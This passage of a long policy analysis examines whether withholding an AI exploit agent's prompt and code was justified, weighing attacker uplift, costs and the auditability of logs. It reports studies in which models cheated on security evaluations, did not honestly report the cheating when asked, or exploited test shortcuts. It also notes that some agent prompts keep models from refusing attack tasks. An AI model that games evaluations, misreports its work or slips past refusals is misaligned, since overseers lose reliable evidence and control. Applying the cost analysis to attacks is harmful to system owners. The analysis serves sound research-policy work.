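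Rohlf's description of the models has held up less well. In 2024 he saw little evidence that they could exploit complex flaws, and he thought the Illinois agent was probably copying from public exploits. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, a model has since built exploits from patches without internet access. In *ExploitGym*, a benchmark for turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, Claude Mythos Preview produced exploits for 157 of the test cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120, with their safeguards switched off for the main experiments. An agent built on such a model does not need a public exploit to copy. Rohlf's count of 11 was good evidence of what GPT-4 had done, but it is weak evidence of what a released agent could do with a stronger model.

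### Measuring the added risk

Rohlf's argument is about marginal uplift, meaning what a published item adds to an attacker's ability beyond what is already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed a framework for arguments of this type in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They used it to assess how much risk a large AI model that anyone can download adds compared with existing technology or with models that stay on a company's computers. For example, a downloadable model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information may already be on the internet. The framework's six steps can also be applied to the Illinois agent as it stood in April 2024.

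1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here, a person with a GPT-4 account and little hacking skill gives the agent new CVE descriptions and attacks systems that still lack the patch.
2. Establish the risk that exists without the release. Human experts, automated tools and public exploits already threaten those systems, and this is where Rohlf's count belongs.
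3. Describe the existing defences. Patching is the main one. OpenAI could also look for abuse and close accounts, which mattered in 2024 because GPT-4 was the only model that had worked in the tests. But Kapoor and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell criminal use from legitimate security research.
4. Look for evidence that the release would add risk. This would require a comparison between attackers who have the Illinois prompt and agent code and attackers who have to write their own. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Rohlf made one.
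5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Software owners could patch faster or run the agent against their own systems first, and OpenAI could try to make its model refuse the published prompt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The largest are whether attackers already had similar agents and how long a prompt written for GPT-4 would remain useful with later models.

Neither side makes the comparison in the fourth step, which weakens both arguments. The April paper's ethics statement names a threat, possible misuse by criminals, but then relies on OpenAI's request and on custom. Rohlf describes the existing risk and assumes that the release would add nothing to it. Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete analysis may still reach the right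 conclusion, although it cannot by itself show that a release adds risk.

They also considered a case close to this dispute, the use of open models to find software vulnerabilities automatically. They judged the marginal risk to be low, partly because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it. They were writing in early 2024 and assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. Their finding is closer to Rohlf's position than to the Illinois group's, but it concerns whole models and the search for flaws, whereas the Illinois agent was good at exploiting flaws and poor at finding them.

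The attacks may add risk even if, as Rohlf remarked in February, they were not new. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) counts a threat as a marginal risk if AI either introduces or amplifies it. On that definition, an old attack that becomes much cheaper adds risk even though security experts have known about it for decades.

The effect of publishing the prompt also depends on the alternative. Publication would have given everyone access to a prompt that complete secrecy would have withheld, but Fang and colleagues had already offered it to people who asked. Compared with that policy, publication would have extended access only to people who would not ask or whose requests would be refused. Criminals presumably make up a larger share of that group than of the public.

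Even a complete analysis of the risk would not be enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework has no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of release, or against what society loses when something stays private. Rohlf's final premise is about that loss.

### What defenders lose

Rohlf says that secrecy leaves "good actors" without all the information they need to defend their systems, but he writes in the same essay that good defence never relies on knowing which exploit or tool an attacker is using. If so, the owner of a vulnerable website loses little by not having the Illinois prompt. A harbour that runs Tidebook needs to know that version 4.2 exists and that it should install it, and it can learn both from the vendor's advisory.

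In Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024), Kang said he was not sure the group's case studies would help anyone stop threats, and he advised organisations to follow ordinary good security practice.

Defenders would gain more from running the agent than from reading its prompt. Whenever a new CVE appeared, a company could point the agent at its own systems and see whether the attack worked, as security testers already do with scanners. Rohlf believes that language models help defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers, but he offers no figures, and the April experiment tested only attacks. A large company with a security team could build its own agent, so smaller organisations would probably benefit most. However, they would also find it hardest to act quickly on what the agent found.

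According to Maruccia, Kang mentioned that security organisations could hinder agents like his by no longer publishing detailed reports on vulnerabilities. Kang doubted that this "security through obscurity", or protecting systems by hiding their weaknesses, would work, and he recommended regular software updates instead. He was talking about vulnerability reports, and Maruccia does not report any comment from him about his own prompts, so it would be wrong to quote the remark as an admission that withholding them was pointless.

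The two views are compatible. Software owners need vulnerability reports to know what to update, so hiding the reports would harm the people they are meant to protect, whereas nobody needs the Illinois prompt to install a patch. But the CVE description is the only item the April experiment showed to be valuable to the agent, and Kang wanted that kind of information to stay public.

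## What readers cannot check without the prompt and code

Rohlf also objected that the secrecy kept readers from checking the April paper's main claim. Fang and colleagues do not report how GPT-4 arrived at its exploits for 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities. It may have worked them out from the CVE descriptions, or found public exploits through its web search tool and run them. Rohlf thought the second more likely. He added that "Verifying any of this is not possible", because the authors had released no data, code or detailed steps.

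### Two explanations of the 87 per cent

Whether an agent can build an exploit from a description or needs somebody else's code matters most in the days just after a flaw becomes public. Tidebook's CVE description appeared on 13 May, and the first script that triggered the flaw appeared on 20 May. The first kind of agent could have attacked harbours during that week, while the second would have had to wait. After 20 May the difference matters less, because a criminal can use a working exploit from either source.

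In some runs, the agent may have read a detailed technical analysis on the web and written its own code from it, which takes more skill than running a finished exploit but less than working from a CVE description alone. Rohlf mentions a flaw in a Python package whose public write-up was so detailed that he would have been surprised if GPT-4 had failed.

Other writers have often assumed that GPT-4 generated the exploits itself. ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* called GPT-4 the only model "capable of successfully writing an exploit", although the article lists search results among the agent's tools. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, gives 87 per cent as GPT-4's success rate when it has the CVE descriptions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats the Illinois results as a qualitative change from older automatic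 exploit generation, which needed expert knowledge, source code and days of computing. That comparison is fair only if GPT-4 generated the exploits itself.

| Observation | If GPT-4 built the exploits | If it found and ran public ones | What the April paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws newer than the training data | High success | High success | 9 of 11 exploited |
| No CVE description | Low success, because finding a flaw is hard | Low success, because the agent does not know what to search for | 1 of 15 exploited |
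| Weaker models | Low success | Low success, because searching and running code also take skill with tools | None exploited |
| Searches and pages opened | Mostly documentation and general techniques | The name of the flaw, then a page with an exploit | Nothing |
| Code the agent ran | Its own, probably after failed attempts | Close to a public exploit | Short accounts of a few attacks |
| Runs without web access | Little change | A sharp fall on flaws with public exploits | No such runs |

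The paper gives numbers only for the first three observations, where the result would be the same under either explanation. The fact that most of the flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data does not show which explanation is right. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out about tests in general that an agent with internet access can find a solution during a test even if the solution is newer than the model.

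The fall to 7 per cent without the descriptions shows how much the agent needed the text. But it does not clearly favour the first explanation, because a CVE description also gives the product's name and the kind of flaw, which are useful search terms.

The token counts also don't show whether the agent copied exploits or composed its own. An average run produced 1,700 tokens of output over about 24 actions, or roughly 70 tokens per action, which is about what an agent would write in either case if the exploits were short. The average input was 347,000 tokens, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the web pages and terminal output that the tools returned. Any exploit the agent fetched would be in that text.

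The 40 per cent success rate per run is perhaps slight evidence against simple copying, since a finished exploit of a few lines should work more often than that. But the agent may have searched in only some runs, or found the right exploit and failed to navigate the website's menus.

By Rohlf's count, at least two of GPT-4's 13 successes did not come from public exploits. GPT-4 could therefore have exploited anywhere from 13 to 87 per cent of the flaws without using one.

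### Rohlf's test of one flaw

Rohlf's own test, in which GPT-4 failed on one flaw, does little to separate the two explanations. Suppose that GPT-4 can exploit this flaw from its description in 40 per cent of attempts, the agent's average rate. It would then fail a single attempt 60 per cent of the time. If it cannot do so without a public exploit, it would fail every time. A reader who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now give the second a probability of

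0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5 per cent.

Five failures in a row would have raised it to 93 per cent.

One failure should change a reader's view only slightly, and even then only if the test resembled the original experiment. Rohlf apparently gave GPT-4 only text, without the Illinois prompt, the tools or a vulnerable system to practise on. An agent that can run commands and see the results might find by trial and error what the description leaves out.

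Rohlf's observation that the description lacked a detail needed for the attack is more useful than the failure itself. The Illinois agent exploited this flaw at least once, so it must have got the detail elsewhere. It could have found it on the web or on the target machine, or guessed it from general knowledge. Rohlf notes that the authors do not state whether the agent could examine the vulnerable software, which makes the target machine harder to rule out.

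### What run logs and an offline test would add

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) makes a comparison close to the one missing from the April paper, though on different tasks. On a public collection of capture-the-flag challenges, practice problems in which a competitor must find a hidden string of text called the flag, an existing agent solved 12.59 per cent without web search and 24.07 per cent with it. The run logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, so the higher score does not show that web search made the agent almost twice as good at hacking. In 63 of those attempts the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a published solution.

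Lee and colleagues had also changed the prompt to make the agent begin each challenge with a web search, so their result doesn't measure how often an agent would look for solutions without being told to. It does suggest that anyone auditing the Illinois result would want to know whether that study's prompt encouraged searching, even if the rest stayed private.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that instructions about searching can change a result considerably. The researchers tested 22 models on 23 challenges from the Cybench collection and audited the log of every run. When the prompt contained no rule against cheating, 78 of the 210 successes involved looking up a solution or searching the test system's own files for the answer. Not counting these successes lowered the average success rate from 41.5 to 26.1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4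 passed ten challenges, only two of them without cheating. One of the 22 tested models did the first round of judging, though the researchers also used automatic pattern checks and a human reviewer.

The same study shows why logs alone could not establish what GPT-4 was capable of. With no rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges and cheated on 11 of them. After Kouremetis and colleagues added three sentences forbidding cheating, it passed 20 without cheating on any, so it apparently had not needed the answers it looked up. Likewise, logs showing that the Illinois agent copied public exploits in those runs would not prove that GPT-4 was unable to write exploits itself. To test that, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment without giving the agent access to public exploits.

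Cutting off the internet completely might make a test on known vulnerabilities too hard, because agents also use it to install software and read documentation. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise for its own tests of this kind, in which the agent may download the target's source code but may not look up exploits or detailed analyses of the flaw. CAISI then checks the logs to see whether the agent followed these rules.

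Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated doesn't work well. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably report it when asked.

Auditors with complete logs can still reach very different cheating rates. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found successful cheating in at least 0.3 per cent of CAISI's Cybench logs. Kouremetis and colleagues report a comparable figure of 15 per cent (78 of 506 runs), and attribute the gap partly to their broader definition of cheating and partly to the absence of any rule against it in their basic prompt. The models also differed, and only two of those in CAISI's logs had succeeded by looking up an answer.

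Kang's own laboratory has corrected results after inspecting what its agents did. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe a GPT-4o agent that kept succeeding at a task that seemed too complex for it. The agent was using a shortcut in the test environment instead of the vulnerability. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates by up to 10 per cent, and tightening an overly lenient check lowered them by up to 32.5 per cent. For the April paper, the researchers judged by hand whether each attack had worked, which gives some protection against such errors, but readers do not have the criteria they used.

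Publishing the logs also lets outsiders find such problems. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair software, publish logs from the agents on its leaderboard. According to CAISI, after users discovered that an agent could find the correct repair in a project's version history, other people checked the old logs to see which results this had affected.

### Rerunning, auditing and building on the work

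Researchers might want the withheld material for several purposes, and each requires different parts of it.

| Purpose | Question | Material needed | Need for the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the experiment | Does the same set-up give the same result again? | Prompt, agent code, exact model version, the 15 test systems and the scoring criteria | Essential |
| Auditing the claim | Do the original runs support what the paper concludes? | Logs of searches, pages opened, actions and outcomes, with the scoring criteria | None, apart from any instructions about searching |
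| Building on the method | Can another group improve the agent or use it on other flaws? | Agent code and prompt, or a description good enough to write new ones | Helpful, but another group can write its own |

*LLMs as Hackers* (2023), which in a later revision compares several hacking agents, including those from Illinois, treats public code and prompts as necessary for reproducing a prototype. That standard is reasonable for rerunning an experiment, but the dispute about web search requires only an audit of the agent's actions. The April experiment with the CVE descriptions consisted of 75 GPT-4 runs with about 1,800 actions in all, which one person could probably read in a few days.

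The Illinois researchers could have kept the prompt private by deleting it and any later passage that repeated it from the logs, while leaving in the searches and the addresses of the pages the agent opened. They could also have left in the agent's code for the 11 flaws with public exploits, so that readers could compare it with what was already on the web, and removed it for the other flaws.

It would also have helped to report in how many of the 30 successful runs the agent had opened a page containing a working exploit. Publishing that number would not have helped an attacker. The authors offered to provide the prompt on request, but the prompt would not show this number because it does not record what the agent did with it.

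Redacted logs require some trust, since readers cannot see whether the deleted passages would change the conclusion. METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, still investigated an incident using more than a thousand logs from which OpenAI had removed some quantitative details. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it considered often unreliable. CAISI suggests that evaluators who cannot release all their logs share those for a representative subset of tasks, or at least describe how they configured the test and checked for cheating.

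### Replication when the model changes

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Illinois experiment. *FORGE* (2026), a paper about an automatic exploit-development system, cites the closest later results. On CVE-Bench, the best agent team exploited 13 per cent of the 40 critical flaws when it had a description of the vulnerability. Another system, CVE-GENIE, reproduced 51 per cent of 841 CVEs, at $2.77 each. These projects used different flaws and different agents, so neither result can confirm or refute the Illinois figure of 87 per cent. If another group tried the original 15 flaws with its own agent and failed, it could not tell whether the published result was wrong or its own prompt was worse. Fang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared their results with those of Phuong and colleagues.

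Anthropic's Firefox tests showed that later models can write exploits without internet access, so it matters much less now whether GPT-4 could. But Kang said the Illinois work was meant to show a trend, which depends on its starting point. If GPT-4 mostly retrieved exploits in 2024, models have improved more since then than comparing the success rates would suggest.

A defender of withholding could reply that exact replication would be impossible even with the prompt, because companies keep changing and withdrawing their models. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) provides good evidence for this. It examined 69 studies and found only five fit for reproduction. It partly reproduced two of these and could not reproduce the other three. Withdrawn models, missing scripts and poor documentation were major obstacles.

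Providers can also withdraw models quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight model variants in one study became unavailable a month after the measurements. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of one of their comparisons because it was no longer available.

A model can change even if its name stays the same. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) applied a published method for detecting hate speech to different versions of GPT-4. One version caught 82 per cent of the hateful posts and another 41 per cent. The original publication had specified only "GPT-4".

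Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences. In 53 of them, readers could not identify the exact model from the details given, and none of the 53 discussed the problem. Readers of the April paper cannot identify the exact version of GPT-4 either. Fang and colleagues give its training cutoff date and price per token, which only narrow down the version. OpenAI's request concerned the prompts, and naming the version would hardly have helped an attacker. Some of the difficulty in repeating the experiment therefore comes from an omission unrelated to security.

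The reply is convincing about an exact rerun today, but less so about April 2024, when other researchers could probably still have used the same version of GPT-4 and tested the prompt within weeks of publication. Replication also doesn't have to be exact to be useful. If the original prompt had worked about equally well with two neighbouring versions of GPT-4, readers would have had more reason to trust the result.

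Researchers can still audit a study after a company withdraws the model, because the logs remain readable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* could no longer run its study as designed, but it re-examined the evidence that had been kept. It withdrew its finding that some model families were inaccessible, because five successful runs contradicted it and the records could not show whether the models, the provider or the study's own test program had caused the failures. If the Illinois researchers have kept their logs, they could still check in the same way how GPT-4 obtained its exploits.

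## How much a prompt and agent code add to the model

In their April 2024 paper, Fang and colleagues present the Illinois agent's 91 lines of code, which include debugging and logging statements, as evidence that such agents are simple to build. That is hard to reconcile with their guess that their lead over an agent from Google DeepMind came largely from the prompt.

Both claims can be true if a short prompt takes a long time to get right. The value of the withheld material then depends on how much effort an attacker would need to write a replacement and how much worse the replacement would perform.

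### The comparison with DeepMind's agent

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind had tested the company's Gemini 1.0 on InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag challenges at high-school level, and it solved 24 of 81. The Illinois agent used a different model, GPT-4, as well as different prompts and targets. The April paper does not separate the effects of these differences.

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues later used DeepMind's collection to test what a better agent could achieve. They began with the collection's original agent, which gave the model only ten actions and a short memory. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 30 per cent of 85 challenges with one attempt at each, almost the same as DeepMind's 29 per cent, and 50 per cent with ten attempts at each.

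The researchers then kept GPT-4o but improved the agent, giving it a full record of its earlier actions, more hacking tools and a fixed format for its commands. They also used ReAct, a published prompting method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. With these changes, GPT-4o solved 83 per cent of the challenges. More attempts cannot explain the whole gain, because the original agent had solved only 50 per cent with ten attempts. A planning step by a stronger model, more actions and five attempts per challenge raised the result to 95 per cent.

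This partly supports the Illinois group's guess by showing that a better agent could make a very large difference to a 2024 model. But Turtayev and colleagues credit the largest improvement to ReAct, which was already public and which the April paper names as the framework of the Illinois agent. Anyone rebuilding that agent would therefore have started with what was probably its most valuable part.

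The Palisade Research team also changed one component of their final agent at a time. The agent solved 78 challenges instead of 81 without the planning step, and 73 without the fixed command format. The largest loss, ten challenges, came from replacing GPT-4o with a smaller model. The team did not test the agent without its custom instructions, so their experiment doesn't show what the exact wording contributed. Some of the challenges may have been in the training data of OpenAI's models, which would make the comparison with Gemini less fair.

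### What an attacker would save

Fang and colleagues' estimate of $8.80 per exploit, from $3.52 a run and a success rate of 40 per cent, leaves out the cost of building the agent. Suppose that an attacker without the Illinois prompt and code needs 80 hours to write replacements and test them. At the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assume for an expert, this comes to $4,000. The 80 hours are an assumption made for this example, though Turtayev and colleagues did improve their agent over several weeks. If *N* is the number of targets, then

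cost per exploit = $4,000 / *N* + $3.52 / 0.40.

Here, a "target" means a system for which the agent has to work out a new attack. Repeating a finished exploit against another copy of the same software takes almost no work.

| | Total for 10 targets | Total for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| With the released agent | $88 ($8.80 each) | $8,800 ($8.80 each) |
| With a rebuilt agent | $4,088 ($408.80 each) | $12,800 ($12.80 each) |
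| With a human expert at $25 per target | $250 ($25 each) | $25,000 ($25 each) |

An attacker with ten targets would hire an expert rather than rebuild the agent, because the expert is much cheaper. Withholding therefore costs this attacker $162, the difference in cost between hiring the expert and using the released agent. Rebuilding becomes cheaper than hiring an expert at about 247 targets. An attacker with 1,000 targets would therefore rebuild the agent and pay $4,000 more than if it had been released, a moderate expense for an operation of that size.

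The table is least realistic for people with little skill or money. They may be unable to build an agent at any price, and they would probably struggle to find an expert willing to break the law for $50 an hour. Withholding the prompts and agent code hinders these people the most. It also delays a large operation by the time it takes to rebuild them, which may matter if the flaw is new and most system owners will patch it within a couple of weeks.

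The example also assumes that the rebuilt agent works as well as the original. If it succeeded in only 10 per cent of runs, each exploit would cost $35.20 in model fees. With 1,000 targets, the total would be $39.20 per exploit, well above the human expert's price. The rebuilt agent would have to succeed in about 17 per cent of runs to match that price. For a large operation, the quality of the prompt and code can therefore matter much more than the cost of writing them.

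Two agents may also succeed about equally often but cost very different amounts to run. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared several agents on ordinary programming tasks. With the same model, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Hacking agents may behave differently, but a badly designed one could waste a lot of an attacker's money.

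### Different agents with the same model

The Illinois group's own experiments suggest that the agent mattered a lot with GPT-4. In February 2024, the agent's success rate fell sharply with a simpler prompt and no background documents. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* includes similar tests on the group's later team of agents. Removing the documents lowered the success rate per run by a factor of 2.1, and so did replacing the specialised agents with a general one. When the researchers removed the planning structure and called the specialists at random, the rate fell by a factor of 13.

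These factors are based on few successes. If each of the 14 flaws got five runs, the full team succeeded about 13 times and the team without planning succeeded once. The tests measured the effect of the agent code and documents, not the wording of the prompts.

However, an elaborate agent could not make up for a weak model. The same team design never succeeded with Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5, two models that anyone could download. *Cybench* (2024), which introduced a set of harder hacking challenges, reached a similar conclusion. Better agent code made a significant difference, but the models' limited reasoning and security knowledge still kept them from solving the hardest challenges.

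With stronger models, the choice of agent seems to matter less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, reports success rates in software repair that ranged from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent with GPT-4o, depending on the agent, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different reports and the second range mixes two models.

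In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) tested the same question on hacking tasks by comparing published hacking systems with Codex, OpenAI's general programming agent. The test set was 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each with a hidden flag. With GPT-5, Codex averaged 67.3 per cent over two passes, while MAPTA, a specialised system with separate roles for planning, attacking and checking, had scored 76.9 per cent. With GPT-5.2, Codex averaged 79.8 per cent and another specialised system scored 85 per cent. With the newer GPT-5.5 and no security features, Codex reached 92.3 per cent.

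A gap of 5 to 10 points is still useful to an attacker, and MAPTA also cost less per challenge than Codex. But small differences are uncertain, because Dhakal and colleagues took the specialised systems' scores from earlier papers and had to repair about 40 of the applications for their own tests. They found larger gaps between ordinary programming agents. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 of the 104 challenges per pass, while the two alternatives solved between 46 and 58. An attacker could therefore gain more by choosing the right ordinary programming agent than by obtaining a specialised one.

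Dhakal and colleagues' test of prompts bears more directly on what the Illinois group withheld. They wrote two sets of security instructions for Codex, and neither helped. Codex solved 70 challenges in each of two passes without the instructions, 64 and 58 with the first set, and 60 and 68 with the second. Two passes are too few to prove that the instructions did harm, since 22 challenges switched between success and failure even when nothing else changed. Codex also comes with a default prompt from OpenAI, so the experiment measures what a security prompt adds to a good general one. Dhakal and colleagues published their prompts but withheld most of their logs to avoid distributing a collection of attacks.

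Galea Curmi and Wilde found that how much a prompt helps depends on the model. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), they used an open-source agent to search a real program for unknown security flaws. They compared a minimal request to look for security flaws with a prompt that gave the model a role, a list of flaw types and advice on avoiding false alarms. The table shows the average number of confirmed flaws over two runs.

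| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 8% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 26% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 134% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 62% |

GPT-5.5, the most capable of the four models, gained the least, at 8 per cent. GLM-5.1, a mid-level model that anyone can download, found 134 per cent more, although the share of its reports that reviewers could not confirm also rose, from 13.3 to 28.4 per cent. Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that results with the minimal prompt could shift by a third between runs, so the gain for GPT-5.5 may be chance, but the one for GLM-5.1 probably isn't. The study measured how well the models find flaws, not how well they exploit a flaw that has already been described.

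*Cochise* (2026), a paper about a reference agent for security testing, also lists making small models usable as one of the benefits of agent code. A good prompt may therefore be most useful to an attacker who cannot afford the best model or wants to avoid a company's monitoring.

Agent design also matters on longer and less predictable tasks. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), agents and human professionals looked for weaknesses in the same real systems. GPT-5 did better than half of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, an agent that coordinates several helpers at once. It did better than only two of them when it ran in Codex, and it came last in a third agent. These differences are much larger than those in Dhakal and colleagues' challenges, perhaps because a tester of real systems must decide where to look and keep track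 of many leads.

In that experiment, the models never refused ARTEMIS's requests, although the same models refused requests from two other agents. The researchers attribute the difference to ARTEMIS's prompts and agent code. Avoiding refusals could be the most useful property of a tested prompt for an attacker using a company's model, because even a very capable model is no help if it refuses the task.

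In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of Semgrep, which sells security tools, says that the biggest differences in the company's tests were between a bare prompt and a model in a decent agent. But in the same tests, GLM-5.2 with a bare prompt slightly outperformed Claude models running in Anthropic's programming agent on one common type of access-control flaw.

### Different models with the same agent

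In Anthropic's N-day study, Xiao and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed the model. The agent had a shell, a text editor and no internet access.

The model received each Firefox patch along with two copies of the browser's JavaScript engine, one from before the fix and one from after. It had three attempts of up to three million tokens each, and a grading program ran every proof of concept on both copies.

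The model then had another three attempts to turn its proof of concept into an exploit. To succeed, it had to read a random secret from a file that the engine should have kept out of reach. Mythos Preview built eight exploits in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the others built none. All six models had the same simple tools, so the tools cannot explain why Mythos Preview did so much better.

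The difference was even larger in an earlier Anthropic test on a set of Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* (2026).

In the Windows tests, the researchers partly made up for the missing source code with a reconstruction of it and a list of changed functions. The models worked on a test machine as a user with few rights. Mythos Preview produced its 18 crashes within six hours for about $2,200, and its eight exploits cost $15,700. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 caused 13 crashes each, but only Mythos Preview gained full control.

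The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* describes the 18 crashes as exploits, more than doubling the true count of eight. Each real exploit cost about $2,000, over 200 times the Illinois figure, though the target software was much better protected. Rebuilding an agent, at the $4,000 assumed above, would cost the same as two of these exploits, so the model would be by far the largest expense in any sizeable operation.

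All 21 Windows flaws became public after the models' training data ended, and the models had no internet access, so it is very unlikely that Mythos Preview copied its exploits. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether the Firefox patches also came out after the training data ended, so the Firefox evidence is a little weaker.

Anthropic's researchers conclude that a single person without specialised expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Their experiment supports the cost estimate better than the claim that no expertise is needed. They had prepared the test machines, the reconstructed source code and scripts that ran each attempt and reported crashes. The Firefox tests also reused an agent and grading program from earlier work. Much of this preparation is routine for a specialist, but a beginner would have to learn it or ask a model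 to help.

The study measures how much the model matters but not how much the prompt adds, because the researchers did not compare different instructions. Anthropic, which sells access to its models, ran the study on its own model and built the tests and the grading program. It tested its publicly available models with their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would have to get past those safeguards to expect the same results.

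According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, half of the 50 models that the security company Forescout tested in 2026 could develop exploits, whereas 93 per cent had failed a year earlier. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, developed them without complex prompts. Forescout also benefits when customers worry about attacks, but its result agrees with the evidence from Anthropic and from Dhakal and colleagues.

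### Exploits that nobody had published

Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations when Anthropic published these results. The Chinese company Z.ai later released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed the download by two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. Before GLM-5.3 was released, Dennison told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing exploits.

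In November 2026, the company Anyday Security reported in *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* that GLM-5.3 could write exploits without an existing exploit to copy. Anyday tested the model on hundreds of patched flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux, giving it only the vendor's advisory and the patch. The model reached at least a repeatable crash on more than 200 flaws. Anyday then searched public databases and found no exploit for 80 per cent of the flaws the model had successfully exploited. The median cost was $25.42.

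Anyday does not give the number of working exploits. Its total of more than 200 includes crashes as well as exploits, and the 80 per cent applies only to the exploits, so a reader cannot work out how many were new. eSecurity Planet's *Anyday Launches Free ExploitTotal AI Tool With 200+ Reported Exploits* (2026) refers to more than 200 reported working exploits, without separating out the crashes. Anyday also does not give the exact number of flaws it tested, so its success rate is unknown.

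Anyday's description of its method has the same gap as the April 2024 paper. The company says that anyone can run GLM-5.3 and "simply ask for an exploit", but it credits "our pipeline" with reaching full control of a Linux system in its main example. It does not publish the prompt or describe the pipeline. If most of the success came from the pipeline, someone who only downloaded the model would do much worse.

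Anyday has a commercial reason to stress the danger. It announced the results to launch ExploitTotal, a website that shows whether AI can exploit a given flaw, and it invited readers of the announcement to book a product demonstration. The verdicts are free, but only "verified defenders" can download the exploit code. The company does not explain in the announcement how it verifies them.

By Anyday's own account, this restriction can't protect much. An attacker who cannot download an exploit could have GLM-5.3 write one for about $25, if the undisclosed pipeline isn't essential. The free verdicts may also help attackers choose their targets. The website, Anyday Security's *Exploit Total* (2026), marks some flaws both "AI Exploitable" and "No public PoC", so a visitor can learn that a working attack is possible before anyone has published one.

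Better evidence about GLM-5.3 comes from Epoch AI, which did not make the model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 built attacks on six recent Firefox releases with about $1,000 of computing. It worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer, so these attacks went further than Anthropic's tests, which targeted only the JavaScript engine. The experiment makes the general claim about current models much more credible, though it does not confirm Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview.

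### The changed case for withholding

These results weaken Rohlf's argument from the number of public exploits. Current models can write exploits that nobody has published, so public exploits for a paper's test cases no longer show that its agent is harmless.

The same progress weakens the case for withholding. If a model can exploit a flaw with a shell, a text editor and ordinary instructions, a research group's prompt adds little. An attacker can download a general programming agent for free and may do nearly as well with it as with a specialised one. Hacking agents have become more dangerous since 2024, but one more prompt probably helps attackers less than it did then, at least if they have access to the best models.

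The fall is smaller for some attackers. A criminal who runs a cheap model on private computers may still gain a lot from detailed instructions, as GLM-5.1 did in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test. One who uses a company's model may need wording that prevents refusals. Someone attacking a large network may need agent code that can follow many leads at once. A research group could therefore publish a plain prompt for a strong model and still have good security reasons to withhold instructions that defeat safeguards.

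Restricting the model offers more protection than restricting the prompt, but only while somebody controls the model. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to offer models of this class to all customers once additional safeguards were ready. Anthropic can later close a customer's account or adjust those safeguards, but Z.ai cannot withdraw copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded or stop them from using those copies with a leaked prompt.

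Without publishing their prompt, the Illinois researchers could test whether it still adds anything to a current model. They could have the model try to exploit the 15 flaws from April 2024 without internet access, once with the original prompt and once with a single sentence asking it to exploit the described flaw. If the success rates were about the same, what the prompt adds to an attack on these flaws would no longer be a reason to withhold it.

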